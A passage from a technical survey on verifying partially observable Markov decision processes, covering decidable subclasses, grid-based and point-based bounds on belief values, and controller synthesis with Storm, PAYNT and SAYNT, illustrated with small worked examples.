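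Testing for the strong condition takes polynomial time, since it only requires inspecting every transition. Testing for the weak one is EXPTIME-complete, and in a model that passes, the state may become known extremely rarely. Belly and colleagues construct a model with *n* + 2 states in which the possible states act as the digits of a binary counter. The right signal lowers the counter by one, while a signal that is too high resets it to its maximum. The state becomes known only when the counter reaches zero, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 22 states, that is 1,048,575 steps even if the counter is never reset.

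These results cover only whether an objective can be achieved with certainty. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, December 2025) extended them to probabilities. It proved that in strongly revealing POMDPs, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of achieving any parity objective, including reaching a target. An optimal policy always exists, so if the best probability is 1, some policy attains it.

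The proof uses an agent that picks at random among the actions that do not lower its maximum probability of reaching a target. Within some number of steps *n*, this agent has at least some probability *q* of learning that it is in a target state or in a state from which no target is reachable. The chance that it has learned neither after *kn* steps is then at most (1 − q)ᵏ. Both *n* and *q* have computable bounds, so an algorithm can compute how far ahead it needs to look, which is not possible for general POMDPs. The algorithm then computes the value for that horizon on a finite set of representative beliefs.

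Revelation helps less when a second player also chooses actions. Deciding whether the first player can achieve a coBüchi objective with probability 1 is then undecidable, even under a natural extension of the strong condition.

Belly and colleagues implemented their algorithm and compared it with three reinforcement-learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO, on the four-state revealing tiger. Over 500 simulations of 500 steps each, none of the learned policies matched the algorithm's. The three methods had trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, although Belly and colleagues report that the learned policies still fell short after moderate tuning. The experiment shows that the algorithm runs, but four states are too few to show how it scales.

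### Models with finitely many beliefs

If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, the belief MDP is an ordinary finite MDP, and standard methods find its exact value. This holds for every acyclic model, in which no run visits a state twice, apart from final states where nothing more happens. Each run therefore has a limited number of steps, so there are finitely many sequences of actions and observations, and these lead to finitely many beliefs.

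The number of beliefs depends on the model. If the agent in the tiger problem may listen at most 20 times, what it knows before opening a door depends only on the number of hints so far and the lead of one side over the other. There are only 231 such combinations, because the order of the hints does not matter. Rabin's bit-storing automaton produces many more beliefs because it keeps track of order.

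A program can quickly check whether a model is acyclic. A cyclic model may also have finitely many reachable beliefs, and the simplest way to test this is to list them. If the program finishes the list, it can solve the model, but until then the user does not know whether it will ever finish.

### Limiting the controller's memory

A designer can also fix the number of memory nodes in advance. If the controller must be deterministic, there are only finitely many candidates, and a program can check them all. In a three-node controller for the corridor robot, each node has one of two actions and one of three next nodes, which gives 6³ = 216 candidates. With ten nodes, two actions and five observations, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

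Random choices can replace some of this memory. Suppose that the corridor robot has no memory, and that *q* is the probability that it actually moves east at each step. The average number of moves is then

⅓ · (1/q + 2/q² + 1/(1 − q)).

This is lowest at q = (7 − √17)/4, which the robot achieves by choosing EAST with probability about 0.774. It then needs 2.94 moves on average, compared with 4.53 if it always goes EAST and 2.35 if it uses the three-node cycle.

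The square root in this small example suggests why random controllers are harder to optimise. The candidates form a continuum, and the best one may involve irrational numbers. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied the simplest such controllers, which ignore all observations and draw every action from one fixed distribution. They proved that deciding whether such a controller can meet a cost target is NP-hard, even with discounting, and at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ ≤ d for given whole numbers. Nobody has proved that the square-root-sum problem is in NP, because nobody knows how many digits may be needed to compare the two sides.

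In an undiscounted version of their construction, an agent starts in one of *n* rooms at random, incurs a cost of cᵢ for every step in room *i*, and leaves that room only by choosing action *i*. If it chooses action *i* with probability πᵢ at each step, its average cost from room *i* is cᵢ/πᵢ. The best probabilities are proportional to √cᵢ, and the lowest average cost over all rooms is (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)²/n. Deciding whether a controller can meet a cost target therefore means comparing a sum of square roots with a number.

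The problem is decidable for controllers with fixed memory, because the value of such a controller is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) show in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether some such controller can reach a target with probability at least λ is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. That problem is in PSPACE but is not known to be in NP.

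Fixing the memory also makes it decidable whether probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 are achievable. Asadi and colleagues proved in 2024 that this problem is then NP-complete. In their example, a blind agent can wait, which may move it unseen from a bad state to a good one, or commit, which succeeds only in the good state. If each wait moves it with probability 1/2, an agent that commits with probability ε at every step succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). This is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

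Limiting memory is reasonable when designing a controller, which has to run on a finite machine anyway. Using such a limit in a safety proof would require knowing how much memory the attacker has.

### Not knowing which model is the right one

In a multiple-environment MDP, the agent sees the state but does not know which of several listed MDPs it is in. The true MDP never changes, and the agent needs one policy that works in all the listed MDPs. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives the examples of guessing a fixed password and of a robot that does not know where a stationary obstacle is.

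*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to show what an agent can learn in this setting. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52, and the player may look at the top card and reshuffle any number of times before naming the missing card. Each new card seen rules out one possibility, so a player who keeps drawing until one possibility remains wins with probability 1, after about 230 draws on average. In the second game, the deck has one duplicate card instead. The player can guess the card seen most often, and this guess is more likely to be right after more draws but is never certain.

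Van der Vegt and colleagues proved that deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every candidate MDP is PSPACE-complete, even for acyclic models. Their algorithm relies on the fact that an agent never has to reconsider an MDP it has ruled out. The list of candidates can therefore shrink only as many times as it has entries, and the algorithm can analyse one list at a time without storing the others. In one family of models, a policy for 40 candidates requires a controller with more than a million memory nodes.

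Their prototype, built on Storm, was faster than a general belief-based method on nearly all their benchmarks, with each run limited to 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. Unlike the SAT-based method they compared it with, it can also prove that no suitable policy exists.

The 2025 paper on card games also covers probabilities below 1. The value here is the success probability in the worst candidate. Deciding whether it is 1 is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time if the number of candidates is fixed. An algorithm can also approximate the value to any accuracy, though it may need doubly exponential memory. Because the value depends on the worst candidate, random choices can help. If the agent must guess between two MDPs, a fixed guess always fails in one of them, while a coin toss succeeds half the time in both. A model that assigns a probability to each candidate is an ordinary POMDP,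 in which random choices don't help.

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues introduced a broader class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in a 2026 paper. In these models, the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. Each possible state then has at most one successor for a given action and observation, so the number of possible states never grows. The class includes the tiger problem and every multiple-environment MDP with a probability for each candidate. For every model in the class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target. A program can test whether a model belongs to the class by checking every combination of state, action and observation. The corridor robot fails the test because after moving EAST from cell 1 it may be in cell 1 or cell 2, and the two look the same.

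### Do real systems meet these conditions?

Some of the restrictions follow from the application. Controllers have finite memory, passwords stay the same during an attack, and designers of randomised distributed algorithms commonly require success with probability 1. But small changes to a system can take it outside the decidable class. For example, an obstacle that moves unseen breaks the assumption that the hidden part of the model stays fixed.

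The case for revealing POMDPs is weaker. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice but leave the question to future work. They had to add signals to the tiger problem to make it revealing. Sensors that are always noisy never identify the state with certainty, however accurate they are.

Belly and colleagues also suggest adding a small chance of revelation to every transition of a POMDP that does not qualify. The agent can ignore the extra signals, so they cannot make it do worse. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 in the modified model, none does in the original. The best success probability in the modified model is also an upper bound on the best in the original, and the algorithm of Asadi and colleagues can compute this bound to any accuracy.

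This bound can be poor, however small the added chance is. Suppose listening tells the agent nothing about the tiger, so the value over an unlimited horizon is 1/2. If each attempt instead reveals the tiger with probability 10⁻⁹, the value jumps to 1, because the agent can wait for the signal, which takes a billion steps on average. With only a million steps, it would succeed with probability about 0.5005. No test of realistic length could tell the two models apart, even though their values differ by 1/2.

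## Bounding the value by exploring beliefs

When a model meets none of these conditions, a model checker can still compute lower and upper bounds on its value. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program, but they are not guaranteed to be close.

Storm computes its upper bound with a method that Bork and colleagues published in 2020. Their nine-state example, mentioned earlier, is small enough to follow step by step. It has seven ordinary states (s₀ to s₆), a target and a dead end. The agent starts in s₀ and tries to reach the target using two actions, *a* and *b*. It recognises the target and the dead end, but it cannot tell s₀, s₅ and s₆ apart, nor s₁ from s₂, nor s₃ from s₄.

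Action *a* in s₀ leads to s₁ with probability 3/5 and to s₂ with probability 1/5. Otherwise the agent stays in s₀. If it sees the signal that s₁ and s₂ share, it believes with probability 3/4 that it is in s₁. Choosing *a* again leads to s₃ with certainty from s₁ and with probability 3/4 from s₂, so the agent reaches s₃ with probability

3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3/4 = 15/16.

Repeating this calculation for every action and observation builds the belief MDP, but a program that does only this may never finish. Along one branch of the example, the belief converges slowly, and each step produces a new belief only slightly different from the last.

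### Letting the policy see the state

The cheapest upper bound avoids beliefs altogether. Let F(s) be the best probability of reaching the target from state *s* for an agent that sees the state. A linear program computes F for all states in polynomial time. Since seeing more cannot hurt, every belief *b* satisfies

V(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · F(s).

This bound is tight when the hidden information matters little. In the orchard game with a hidden thief, Volk and colleagues obtain 0.66574 for players who see the trees, which is 0.006 above the true value for players who do not.

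The bound is useless in the nine-state example. An agent that sees the state reaches the target with probability 1 by choosing *a* in s₃ and s₆ and *b* everywhere else, so the upper bound is 1. The agent in the POMDP cannot follow this policy because it chooses different actions in s₅ and s₆, which look the same, and no POMDP policy attains 0.7.

### Replacing a belief with a mixture

A better bound gives the agent less information. Suppose that a weighted coin decides whether the state comes from belief b₁ or from belief b₂. An agent that learns the result can choose the best policy for that belief. An agent that does not learn it holds a mixture of the two beliefs, and it cannot do better, because the first agent could always ignore the coin. If *w* is the probability of b₁, then

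V(w·b₁ + (1 − w)·b₂) ≤ w·V(b₁) + (1 − w)·V(b₂).

A function with this property is convex. The property also holds for mixtures of more than two beliefs, so upper bounds for a few beliefs give upper bounds for every mixture of them.

Take the belief that assigns 2/3 to s₃ and 1/3 to s₄. Two nearby beliefs are certainty of s₃ and an even split between s₃ and s₄. Only the even split gives any probability to s₄, and it gives 1/2. Its weight must therefore be 2/3, since 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. Certainty of s₃ gets the remaining 1/3. The result is

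V(⅔ s₃, ⅓ s₄) ≤ ⅓ · V(s₃) + ⅔ · V(½ s₃, ½ s₄).

With three look-alike states the calculation is similar. Another belief in the example assigns 1/2 to s₀, 1/6 to s₅ and 1/3 to s₆. Its neighbours are certainty of s₀, certainty of s₅ and a mixed belief with 1/4 on s₅ and 3/4 on s₆. The mixed belief has to supply all of s₆, so its weight is (1/3)/(3/4) = 4/9. It also supplies 1/9 of the probability of s₅, which leaves 1/18 for certainty of s₅ and 1/2 for certainty of s₀. (The equations printed in the paper swap these last two.)

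William Lovejoy used such mixtures in 1991 to turn the infinite belief MDP into a finite one, and both PRISM and Storm build on Lovejoy's idea:

1. Choose a finite set of beliefs, the grid, which includes the initial belief.
2. For each grid belief and each action, compute the possible next beliefs with Bayes' rule.
3. Replace each next belief with a mixture of its grid neighbours. The probability of moving to a neighbour is the probability of the observation times the neighbour's weight.
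4. Solve the resulting finite MDP.

In step 3 the agent learns which neighbour the random draw selected. This extra information can only help the agent, so the value of the finite MDP is never below the true value.

The coarsest grid contains only beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state. Each draw then reveals the state, which gives the fully observable bound, 1 in the example. Bork and colleagues add two mixed beliefs, the even split between s₃ and s₄ and the belief with 1/4 on s₅ and 3/4 on s₆. With the resulting 11 grid beliefs, the bound falls to 3/4. This proves that no policy reaches the target with probability 0.8, but a policy might still reach it with probability 0.7.

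### How fine the grid must be

Storm uses regular grids. At resolution η, the grid contains every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 1/η. By default, Storm starts with η = 3 and doubles the resolution where it needs a finer grid.

The accuracy of the bound can depend as much on where the grid points lie as on how many there are. Suppose an agent must bet on which of two equally likely states it is in and cannot tell them apart, so it wins with probability 1/2. At resolution 3, the even split is not on the grid, so a random draw replaces it with a belief that gives one state probability 2/3, and the upper bound is 2/3. At resolution 6, the even split is on the grid and the bound is exact.

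The number of grid beliefs over *n* states that share an observation is the binomial coefficient

C(η + n − 1, n − 1).

For 20 states, a grid at resolution 3 has only 1,540 beliefs, but it is very coarse. The uniform belief, which assigns 0.05 to each state, first appears at resolution 20, where the grid has about 69 billion beliefs. If the resolution has to grow in proportion to the number of look-alike states, the grid grows exponentially in that number. Storm adds only the grid beliefs it reaches, which helps if a run visits few of them.

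Long runs cause another problem, because every draw gives the agent a new hint. Suppose the agent in the betting example may wait before it bets, and each wait moves the system from the left state to the right with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.1. The probability of the right state then rises from 1/2 towards 2/3, so the value is 2/3. At resolution 2, the grid contains only the even split and the two certainties. After one wait, the right state has probability 0.55, which the grid MDP turns into the even split with probability 0.9 and certainty of the right state with probability 0.1. The agent can keep waiting until it gets that certainty and then bet without risk of losing, so the bound is 1, the same as for an agent that sees the state. At resolution 4, the bound falls to 3/4.

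A finer grid solves the problem here, but it cannot solve it in every POMDP, because no method has upper bounds that always converge. Asadi and colleagues' grid for revealing POMDPs avoids the problem because their finite horizon limits the number of steps over which its errors can add up.

### Refining the bound and knowing when to stop

If the grid MDP is too large to build, Storm can stop exploring at a belief *b* and insert a cut-off, which jumps to the target with probability U(b) and to the dead end otherwise. U(b) must be an upper bound on V(b), and the fully observable bound is a convenient choice. In the nine-state example, this choice does not help with beliefs about s₅ and s₆, because an agent that knows which of the two states it is in can always reach the target.

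Bork and colleagues therefore solve a rough version of the MDP first and improve it in rounds. Each round can explore beliefs that the previous round cut off, make the grid finer, and recompute the mixtures for beliefs that now have closer neighbours.

Storm explores a belief only if the upper and lower bounds on its value differ by more than a tolerance, which starts at 10% and shrinks to a quarter of its size after every round. From the second round on, a nearly optimal policy from the previous round must also reach the belief, because beliefs that only bad policies reach have little effect on the maximum.

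To decide which grids to refine, Storm gives every belief a score. If a belief covers *n* states and its heaviest neighbour has weight *w*, the score is

(n·w − 1) / (n − 1).

The score is 1 for a belief on the grid and 0 for one whose *n* neighbours all have the same weight. The two beliefs whose weights appear above score 1/3 and 1/4, so neither has a neighbour that represents it well. An observation's score is the lowest among its beliefs, adjusted for how fine its grid already is. Storm refines the observations that score below a threshold, which rises from 0.1 towards 1, so every observation with badly represented beliefs is eventually refined.

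The loop ends when the upper bound is at most λ, which proves the user's claim that the value does not exceed λ. For λ = 0.75, the grid of 11 beliefs is enough. For λ = 0.7, the claim is true, but the proof needs a tighter bound. For λ = 0.6, the claim is false because some policy attains 0.65, and the loop would run until it exhausted time or memory. Only a lower bound can settle that case. Sometimes a round leaves nothing to refine, in which case the bound is exact.

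The user can also stop the loop early and keep the last bound. This is safe only if the program solves the finite MDP reliably. Standard value iteration approaches the solution from below, so stopping it too soon gives a number slightly too small to be an upper bound. Storm uses optimistic value iteration, a variant that guarantees a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶.

### Lower bounds from a policy at the frontier

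A lower bound requires an actual policy, because convexity does not provide such a bound. In the betting example, both certain beliefs have value 1, but the even split between them has value 1/2.

Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, explore a finite part of the belief MDP without a grid. At its frontier, where exploration stops, the agent switches to a fixed policy σ. If σ reaches the target from state *s* with probability Uσ(s), the cut-off value of a belief is

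Σₛ b(s) · Uσ(s) ≤ V(b).

The inequality holds because σ is one of the policies available to the agent. Within the explored part, the program picks the best action at every belief, so the result is at least as good as using σ from the start.

In the nine-state example, the best memoryless policy always chooses *a* and succeeds with probability 37/64, or about 0.578. If the policy used at the frontier instead chooses *a* in s₀, s₅ and s₆ and *b* in s₁ to s₄, exploring a single step shows that the agent should begin with *b* before switching to this policy. This raises the lower bound to 23/36, or about 0.639. The grid of 11 beliefs gives an upper bound of 0.75, so the gap is 0.111, compared with 0.422 between the memoryless policy and the fully observable bound.

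Storm has to choose the frontier policy heuristically, so it solves the fully observable MDP and combines the best actions of states that share an observation. For instance, an agent that sees the state would choose *a* in s₃ and *b* in s₄, so the combined policy can choose randomly between *a* and *b*. In the 2022 experiments, Storm stopped exploring once the number of beliefs exceeded the number of states times the size of the largest group of states sharing an observation. This limit would be 27 for the nine-state example.

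A poorly guessed policy can make the bound worthless. Suppose the objective is to avoid bad states forever, and the guessed policy enters one with probability 1% at each step. It will eventually enter one, so its cut-off value is 0. Exploring further does not help alone, because staying safe for finitely many steps does not guarantee staying safe forever. The bound rises above 0 only if the explored part contains a loop of beliefs in which the system can safely remain, or if the program finds a better frontier policy. Such a loop may not exist when the beliefs keep changing.

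### Clipping a belief

Cut-offs also work poorly when beliefs converge without repeating, because the program has to stop exploring at some point. The 2022 paper offers an alternative called clipping, which removes a little probability from a belief so that the rest, once rescaled, is a belief the program can explore instead.

Suppose that clipping turns *b* into b̃ by removing probability δ(s) from each state *s*, and let Δ be the total removed. Let L(s) be the lowest probability with which any policy reaches the target from *s*, even a policy that sees the state. Then

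V(b) ≥ (1 − Δ) · V(b̃) + Σₛ δ(s) · L(s).

To see why, suppose the agent acts as if its belief were b̃. With probability 1 − Δ, the state is distributed according to b̃, and the agent does as well as it expects. Otherwise, its policy may be entirely wrong, but no policy does worse than L(s) from state s.

The belief with 2/3 on s₃ and 1/3 on s₄ shows how clipping relates to the grid. Removing 1/3 from s₃ leaves 1/3 on each state, which rescales to the even split. Therefore

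V(⅔ s₃, ⅓ s₄) ≥ ⅓ · L(s₃) + ⅔ · V(½ s₃, ½ s₄).

This is the earlier upper bound with L(s₃) in place of V(s₃). The upper bound assumes the agent does as well as possible with the removed probability, and the lower bound assumes it does as badly as possible. If the value of the even split were known, the two bounds for this belief could differ by at most 1/3.

For a complete calculation, return to the blind agent that can wait or commit, whose chance of still being in the bad state halves with every wait. After two waits, that chance is 1/4. Clipping this away gives certainty of the good state, which has value 1. Since L is 0 in the bad state, the lower bound is

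¾ · 1 + ¼ · 0 = 3/4.

After ten waits, clipping removes 1/1,024 of the probability and gives a bound of about 0.999. The beliefs never repeat, but the program can replace any of them with the same known belief by removing a small amount of probability, which shrinks with each wait. In general there are many beliefs to clip to, and Storm solves a mixed-integer linear program to find the one that requires removing the least probability.

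Clipping works less well for costs. The corridor robot that has failed twice is in cell 4 with probability 0.736. Clipping to the belief that it is certainly in cell 4 means assuming the worst policy for the remaining probability, and that policy takes 110 moves on average from cell 1 and 100 from cell 2. The resulting bound is about 28 moves, although continuing the three-step cycle takes fewer than two on average. If the robot could also stand still, it would never arrive under the worst policy, and the bound would be infinite. Bork and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in their experiments clipping seldom improved on plain cut-offs.

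Fijalkow and colleagues use a similar operation in their 2026 algorithm for posterior-deterministic POMDPs, where the bounds provably converge. The algorithm drops a state from the belief once its probability falls below a small threshold θ. Each dropped state adds at most θ to the error. In this class the number of possible states never grows, so the total error from these drops is at most θ times the number of states in the initial belief. In other POMDPs, new possible states can keep replacing the dropped ones.

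### Sampling beliefs instead of laying out a grid

Point-based methods from planning research, such as the widely used planner SARSOP, instead choose beliefs by simulating promising courses of action, then improve the bounds at those beliefs.

The lower bound uses a set of vectors, each listing one policy's probability of success from every state. For any belief, the program averages each vector's entries, weighted by the belief, and keeps the highest average. A policy found for one belief can therefore improve the bound at others. The upper bound uses mixtures, as on a grid, but the points are beliefs the search has visited. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) applied SARSOP to model checking in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* because regular grids grow too quickly when many states are hidden.

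The error bounds of these methods usually depend on discounting. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, use HSVI2 to explain why. HSVI2 searches in trials. Each trial starts at the initial belief and repeatedly picks the action with the highest upper bound, then an observation that leads to a belief with a large gap between its upper and lower bounds. The trial stops after *t* steps if the gap is at most ε·γ⁻ᵗ, where ε is the desired accuracy and γ the discount factor. The permitted gap grows with *t* because later rewards matter less. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, it exceeds 1 after 90 steps, and every trial ends by then because a gap between probabilities cannot be larger than 1.

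A solver that keeps the discount bounds the discounted value. Late successes count for less in that value, so the solver's upper bound may lie below the true probability.

Without a discount, the permitted gap no longer grows, so a trial can cycle forever through the same beliefs. Loops can also keep an upper bound from falling. Suppose the agent can move freely between two beliefs, and the only way out succeeds with probability at most 0.6. If both upper bounds start at 1, the program sets each belief's new bound to the larger of 0.6 and the other belief's bound, which is still 1, so neither bound ever changes.

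Bouton and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 and write that unlimited computing time would give any desired precision. By the theorem on approximation, this cannot be true for every POMDP. A separate flaw affects requirements on infinite runs. For these, they compute a set of success states from which an agent *that sees the state* can meet the requirement with certainty, and they treat reaching this set as meeting the requirement. Suppose that an agent must stay safe forever in one of two rooms that look the same but have different safe actions. Both rooms are success states, so the method returns 1, but if the rooms are equally likely, the agent has only an even chance of choosing the safe action. For such requirements, the method gives a valid upper bound that may be higher than the true value, a problem that does not affect ordinary reachability.

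An earlier solution to the problem of loops, *Goal-HSVI* by Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal and requires every transition to have a positive cost, so an agent that loops forever accumulates unlimited cost. When the objective is to maximise the probability of reaching a target, looping adds no such cost, and the agent may also enter a dead end from which it cannot reach the target.

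Ho and colleagues designed the HSVI-RP algorithm for this case. It merges identical beliefs into one node of a graph, so a loop appears as a loop instead of an endless path. Trials have a maximum length, which starts at 200 steps in their experiments and increases when the bounds stop improving. The search also favours actions and observations that it has rarely explored, to avoid repeating the same trial.

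To lower the upper bounds inside loops, HSVI-RP periodically recomputes them from below. It keeps the upper bounds of unexplored beliefs at the frontier, resets all other beliefs to their lower bounds, and repeats the update until the values stop changing. In the example with two beliefs, if both lower bounds are 0, the values rise from 0 to 0.6, the correct bound.

HSVI-RP returns a lower and an upper bound at any time, and Ho and colleagues prove that both are valid. They also prove that the lower bound converges to the value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The blind agent that waits and commits does not meet this condition because waiting once more always helps, so it has no optimal policy. The upper bound converges if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. Otherwise it may stall, because lowering it further would require exploring infinitely many beliefs. PRISM's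 grid method cannot guarantee convergence for every undiscounted POMDP either, although Ho and colleagues credit it with guaranteed convergence.

HSVI-RP still needs a policy to start from. Ho and colleagues use policies that ignore all observations, but on most of their test problems these policies guarantee a probability of 0. They suggest combining HSVI-RP with PAYNT, which often finds a good small controller quickly.

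## Searching for a small controller and checking it

A program can also start from the policy instead of the beliefs. It guesses a finite-state controller, computes its value and tries another if the value is too low. This check is decidable, but the number of controllers makes the search difficult.

### The product of a model and a controller

Take a POMDP with a set S of states and a deterministic controller with a set N of memory nodes. If the controller is in node *n* and sees observation *z*, it takes action γ(n, z) and moves to node δ(n, z). The current state and node therefore determine the probabilities of everything that follows, and the pairs (s, n) form a Markov chain. If O(s) is the observation in state *s*, the probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

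T(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

This chain, the product of the POMDP and the controller, has at most |S| · |N| states. Let x(s, n) be the probability of reaching the target from (s, n). It is 1 at the target and 0 wherever no path leads to the target. Every other pair contributes one linear equation:

x(s, n) = Σₛ′ T(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) · x(s′, δ(n, O(s))).

A computer can solve such a system of equations in polynomial time. A POMDP with 1,000 states and a ten-node controller give at most 10,000 equations, even if the belief MDP is infinite. For the corridor robot and its three-node cycle, nine similar equations give the average of 2.35 moves.

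The check does not depend on how the controller was found, so a bad search heuristic can slow the search but cannot make a poor controller pass. A successful search therefore always ends with a certificate for the model, up to the numerical precision of the model checker.

A practical method has to reject many controllers at once, because checking them one at a time is feasible only for the smallest problems. With *k* nodes, *A* actions and *Z* observations, there are (A·k)^(k·Z) deterministic controllers. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze with 11 states, four actions and six observations. The maze has 4⁶ = 4,096 controllers with one node and 8¹², or about 69 billion, with two.

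### PAYNT: one MDP for a whole family

PAYNT takes a POMDP, a property and a family of controllers, such as all those with two nodes. To bound how well any controller in the family can do, it drops the rule that a controller must make the same choice in states that look alike. The choices in the product of the POMDP and the controller are then independent, which makes the product an ordinary MDP that Storm can solve efficiently. Every controller in the family is still a policy of this MDP, so none can do better than the MDP's best policy.

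Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty*, describe the resulting loop:

1. Solve the MDP for the family.
2. If even the best policy misses the threshold, discard the family.
3. If the best policy makes the same choice wherever states look alike, it is a controller in the family. Save it, and require later controllers to beat its value.
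4. Otherwise, pick a node and an observation for which the policy makes conflicting choices. Split the family so that no part allows both choices, and repeat the loop for each part.

Suppose the corridor robot must reach its goal in fewer than three moves on average, using a single-node controller. In the MDP for the family of such controllers, the robot sees its cell and can reach the goal in 1.56 moves on average, so PAYNT cannot discard the family. The best policy in this MDP goes EAST in cells 1 and 2 but WEST in cell 4, which looks the same. PAYNT therefore splits the family into "always EAST" and "always WEST". These average 4.53 and about 70 moves, so PAYNT discards both.

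Here each part contains only one controller, but in larger families a single bound can eliminate millions. The number depends on where PAYNT splits the family. PAYNT estimates how much the conflicting actions' consequences differ, multiplies this by how often the choice arises under the policy, and splits where the result is largest.

PAYNT can also use one failed candidate to rule out others. Suppose it is designing a power manager for a device that queues requests, and a candidate whose queue holds only one request loses too many of them. If the model checker finds that the short queue alone causes the failure, even when the device never sleeps, PAYNT can discard every candidate with that queue length. Finding the smallest set of choices that causes a failure is NP-complete, so PAYNT uses a fast approximate method. This helps most when the MDP for the family is much larger than the chain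 for one controller.

If no controller is good enough, PAYNT adds memory only for observations where more memory seems useful. In the maze, the agent must go right in one cell and left in another that looks the same, so no deterministic one-node controller is certain to reach the exit. Allowing a second node for this observation alone gives 8⁷ (about 2.1 million) candidates instead of 69 billion. PAYNT then adds a node for one more observation and finds a controller that takes 7.17 steps on average.

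### What an exhausted family excludes

When PAYNT has discarded or solved every part of a family, it has proved that no controller in the family beats the best one found. The result says nothing about larger controllers. For the corridor robot, one can work out the best deterministic controller of each size by hand:

| Nodes | Candidates | Best rule | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | EAST always | 4.53 |
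| 2 | 16 | WEST once, then EAST always | 2.78 |
| 3 | 216 | EAST, EAST, WEST, repeated | 2.35 |

A search for a controller that averages fewer than 2.5 moves fails with one node and with two, then succeeds with three. The first two failures do not indicate whether trying three nodes is worthwhile.

The result also depends on the kind of controller in the family. No deterministic one-node controller gets the robot to its goal in fewer than three moves on average, but the randomised one described earlier takes 2.94. Controllers also differ in whether they can use the next observation when they update their memory. In one small POMDP, the best two-node controller takes 12 steps with this ability and 14 without it. An optimal controller without it needs at least four nodes.

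PAYNT's faster settings weaken the guarantee further because they skip some controllers, and only a complete search can show that a family contains nothing better. In the 2022 experiments, the default search fixed many choices to match the best policy of the MDP and did not try the alternatives. It also removed controllers that seemed to duplicate others, which can remove the best one if PAYNT adds memory several times. On one robot grid, the default search found a controller with a success probability of 0.92, while a search that kept all the alternatives found one with 0.93.

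A controller search sometimes determines the optimal value over all policies. The MDP for a full family has the same value as the model in which the agent sees the state, and no policy can beat that value. A controller that reaches it is therefore optimal, however much memory other policies have. Andriushchenko and colleagues found such a controller for another version of the robot grid, where the bound is 0.93.

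### Two small models that favour opposite methods

Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, use two small models to compare controller search with belief exploration.

The first has a start state, two states, L and R, that look the same to the agent, and a target. The first step leads to L or R with equal probability. From L, action α leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent in L. From R, α leads to L with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent in R. Action β does the same with L and R exchanged. The goal is to reach the target in as few steps as possible.

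An optimal policy is to choose α every time. From L this takes two steps on average, and from R it takes four, two of them to get to L. The total is

1 + ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 4.

A one-node controller can follow this policy, and PAYNT finds it in less than a second. The beliefs, however, never repeat. Each time α fails to reach the target, L becomes more likely, and its probability runs through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. (The paper's diagram gives 7/8 for the fourth value, but Bayes' rule gives 4/5.)

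Storm therefore has to stop exploring at some point and switch to another policy. After exploring 1,000 beliefs, it switched to one that chooses actions at random, and the resulting controller took about 4.1 steps. The error is small here but grows with the model. *Improving Synthesis of Finite State Controllers for POMDPs Using Belief Space Approximation* (Macák, 2023) describes a version with 100 intermediate states. Storm explored a million beliefs in that version and its controller still took over 2,100 steps, while controller search found the optimal value of 98 almost immediately.

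Checking the controller in the small model proves that four steps are achievable, but not that four is the minimum. An agent that sees the state needs only three, so the simplest lower bound is one step below what the controller achieves.

The second model has nine states, and the agent can reach only nine beliefs, so belief exploration easily solves it exactly. The best policy starts with action γ, plays β twice if it sees a "yellow" observation, and otherwise plays α. This policy takes three different actions in states that look alike, so a controller needs three nodes to follow it.

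PAYNT solved this model by covering about 20 billion candidates with 545 model-checking queries, an average of about 37 million candidates per query. It found the best controller after 105 queries and used the other 440 to prove that no three-node controller is better.

The search was slow partly because it was guided by a policy that assumes the state is fully observable. That policy starts with action δ, which is a good choice if the agent can see which state comes next. In the POMDP, δ leads to states that look alike but require different actions, so the agent cannot avoid the risk of ending in a failure state. When PAYNT was guided instead by the policy from belief exploration, it left out δ at first and went straight to controllers with three nodes. It then found the best controller after 23 queries, and the total number of queries fell by a factor of ten.

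These results depend on whether a good policy needs little memory and whether the agent can reach only a few beliefs. The number of states does not predict either result.

### SAYNT: alternating the two searches

SAYNT combines the methods so that each can use the other's results. Its input is a POMDP, an objective and a time limit. By default, it repeats these steps until the time runs out:

1. PAYNT searches for a controller for 60 seconds.
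2. Storm explores beliefs for 10 seconds and uses PAYNT's controller wherever it stops exploring.
3. SAYNT turns Storm's policy into a controller, with one node for each explored belief plus the nodes of PAYNT's controller.
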